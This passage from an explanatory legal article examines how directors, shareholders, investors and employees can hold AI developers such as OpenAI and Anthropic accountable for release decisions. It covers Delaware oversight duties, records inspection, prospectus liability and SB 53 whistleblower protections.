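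*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for a company's most important risks. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and its minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The company's compliance with food regulations in its factories did not show that the directors had monitored food safety.

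Two years later, a lower Delaware court applied this reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 MAX had crashed twice, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and heard about safety mainly when management chose to raise it. The judge let the central claim go ahead, and the directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle.

OpenAI's directors would have a better defence against the first kind of claim, because their board has had the SSC since 2024. A shareholder would more plausibly argue that the directors had a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. The shareholder would need to know what management told the SSC about the losses of control, and when. An incident known only to the research team would be poor evidence against the directors. It might be good evidence against an executive, because a Delaware court held in 2023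 that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas.

California's SB 53 may have made these claims somewhat easier. Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for a business risk that turned out badly, but directors may not knowingly let a company break the law. Before SB 53 took effect, skipping a step in a voluntary safety framework was arguably only a business risk. A director who knowingly allowed it now would find it much harder to defend as a matter of judgement.

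### Minutes and messages

A shareholder who suspects a breach can ask to inspect the company's books and records before suing. This takes a sworn written demand stating a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, the shareholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order the inspection. The shareholder must show a credible basis for the suspicion, which is a low standard but requires more than curiosity.

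In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court decided when an investor's inspection of company records can include email. KT4 had invested in Palantir, a data analysis company, and suspected it of wrongly changing an agreement to reduce investors' rights. The court held that KT4 could inspect emails because Palantir had conducted much of the relevant business by email, so the formal documents alone would not serve KT4's purpose. It added that if a company documents its actions in minutes, resolutions and official letters, it will usually have to produce only those.

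In March 2025, Delaware wrote this preference for formal records into law by narrowing what shareholders can inspect. The law now lists the records a shareholder can normally inspect, including minutes of the board and its committees, records of their actions, and materials given to directors in connection with those actions. If a company lacks minutes or certain other listed records, the court can order it to produce the functional equivalent. To get any other specific record, the shareholder must show a compelling need for it and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it is essential.

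Suppose that on Monday a chief executive and two directors agree by text message to launch a model. On Thursday, the board's safety committee hears a summary of the tests, and its secretary writes that the committee "reviewed the results and raised no objection". A shareholder who asks about the launch will get Thursday's minutes. Because those minutes exist, the shareholder cannot ask for the text messages as a substitute and would have to meet the much harder test to get them. If the company had kept no minutes, the messages might be the closest thing to a record of the directors' decision, and the court could order the company to hand them over.

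A company with better formal records can therefore find it easier to keep an informal decision private. Minutes can still help shareholders, as Blue Bell's did by showing how little the directors had discussed safety. But a company's lawyers have reason to recommend minutes that record that safety came up at every meeting and include little detail about who argued for what.

The Boeing shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages, including internal emails, through an inspection before they filed their main complaint. Because of the change, a shareholder of an AI company today would probably receive a small fraction of that.

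The SAG's records may be harder still to obtain, because it is a group of managers, not a committee of the board. A Safeguards Report is on the list only if directors received it in connection with an action by the board or a committee. If the SSC hears a briefing and lets a release go ahead without voting, OpenAI could argue that the committee took no action and the briefing papers are therefore not on the list. If the board had to vote on each major release, shareholders would have a stronger claim to the evidence behind it.

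Inspection is also slow, and companies usually insist that the shareholder keep the documents confidential. The public tends to learn their contents only if the shareholder quotes them in a lawsuit. At Boeing, that happened about two years after the second crash.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus attributes the delay of its training run to the company as a whole, without specifying whether Amodei, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board made the decision. US securities law requires a prospectus to describe the company's directors, senior executives and material risks, but no rule specifically requires it to name the person who approves a model's release.

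Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a prospectus. If Anthropic's prospectus had said that a particular officer must approve every release, and a product team had launched a model without that approval, investors might have a case. A vaguer description would be harder to challenge. In federal court, investors generally cannot demand internal documents until a judge has decided that their complaint is strong enough to proceed. Before then, they would need a good deal of evidence from elsewhere, probably from an employee.

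### What employees may report

When Bonta sued OpenAI, his office encouraged anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. An employee can come forward within days, without suing or owning shares. But the employee bears most of the risk, and may lose a job, a professional network and valuable equity even if the law is on their side.

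SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for such a report or enforce a contract that prevents one. If it retaliates, they can sue and recover their legal fees.

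A product manager or an executive's assistant would usually fall outside this group. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they tell the government or a superior about something they reasonably believe violates the law. It gives them less protection if they report a decision that looks dangerous but breaks no rule.

Large developers must also give their safety employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A board could learn of an informal decision much sooner this way than through a lawsuit. However, if only four people were on the call where the decision was made, it is easier to work out who reported it.

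Some companies had set up reporting channels before the law required them. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a way to report non-compliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer, who would otherwise receive complaints about his own decisions.

Federal protection is less complete. Federal law protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report suspected securities fraud, and no company may stop its staff from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged such reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect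 people who report an AI company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It does not appear to have become law.

Confidentiality agreements restrict reports to the government less than many employees may assume. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Neither that immunity nor SB 53's protections cover disclosures to journalists. If a company lawyer gave advice on the call, an employee would also need a lawyer's help to work out what they could repeat.

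### Whether a pre-meeting is reportable

SB 53 does not prohibit executives from discussing a launch before a committee meets. An employee's protection for reporting such a discussion therefore depends on how the discussion affected the formal approval and on the employee's job. The table shows how the California rules apply to reports to the attorney general.

| What the employee reasonably believes | Safety employee | Other employee |
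|---|---|---|
| Executives discussed the test results before the committee met | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Executives fixed the launch before the results, and the committee then approved it | Protected if the framework forbids this or the company described the approval falsely | Same |
| Executives launched without an approval the framework requires | Protected | Protected |
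| Executives agreed to ignore evidence of a specific catastrophic danger | Protected even if no rule was broken | Protected only if it also seems to violate a law |

Ratification, in the second row, is the hardest to report. An employee could raise it with a manager or director, and most companies would presumably allow that. But someone who reported it to the state would have to explain which rule the early decision broke, and published frameworks rarely contain such a rule.

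Whether a release bypassed a company's safety process can depend on disputed wording. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its experts, including the SAG, had confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, Fortune (2026) reported. An employee who shared the watchdog's reading might have been wrong, but the law requires only that the belief be reasonable.

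Executives, their assistants, and the product and sales staff who act on an informal decision are the most likely to hear of it. SB 53 mainly protects safety staff, who may hear of it last. A sales employee who has to confirm a launch date before the safety results arrive may know more about the actual decision than anyone on the safety committee. For protection, that employee would have to rely on general whistleblower law and show that promising the date early seemed to break a rule.
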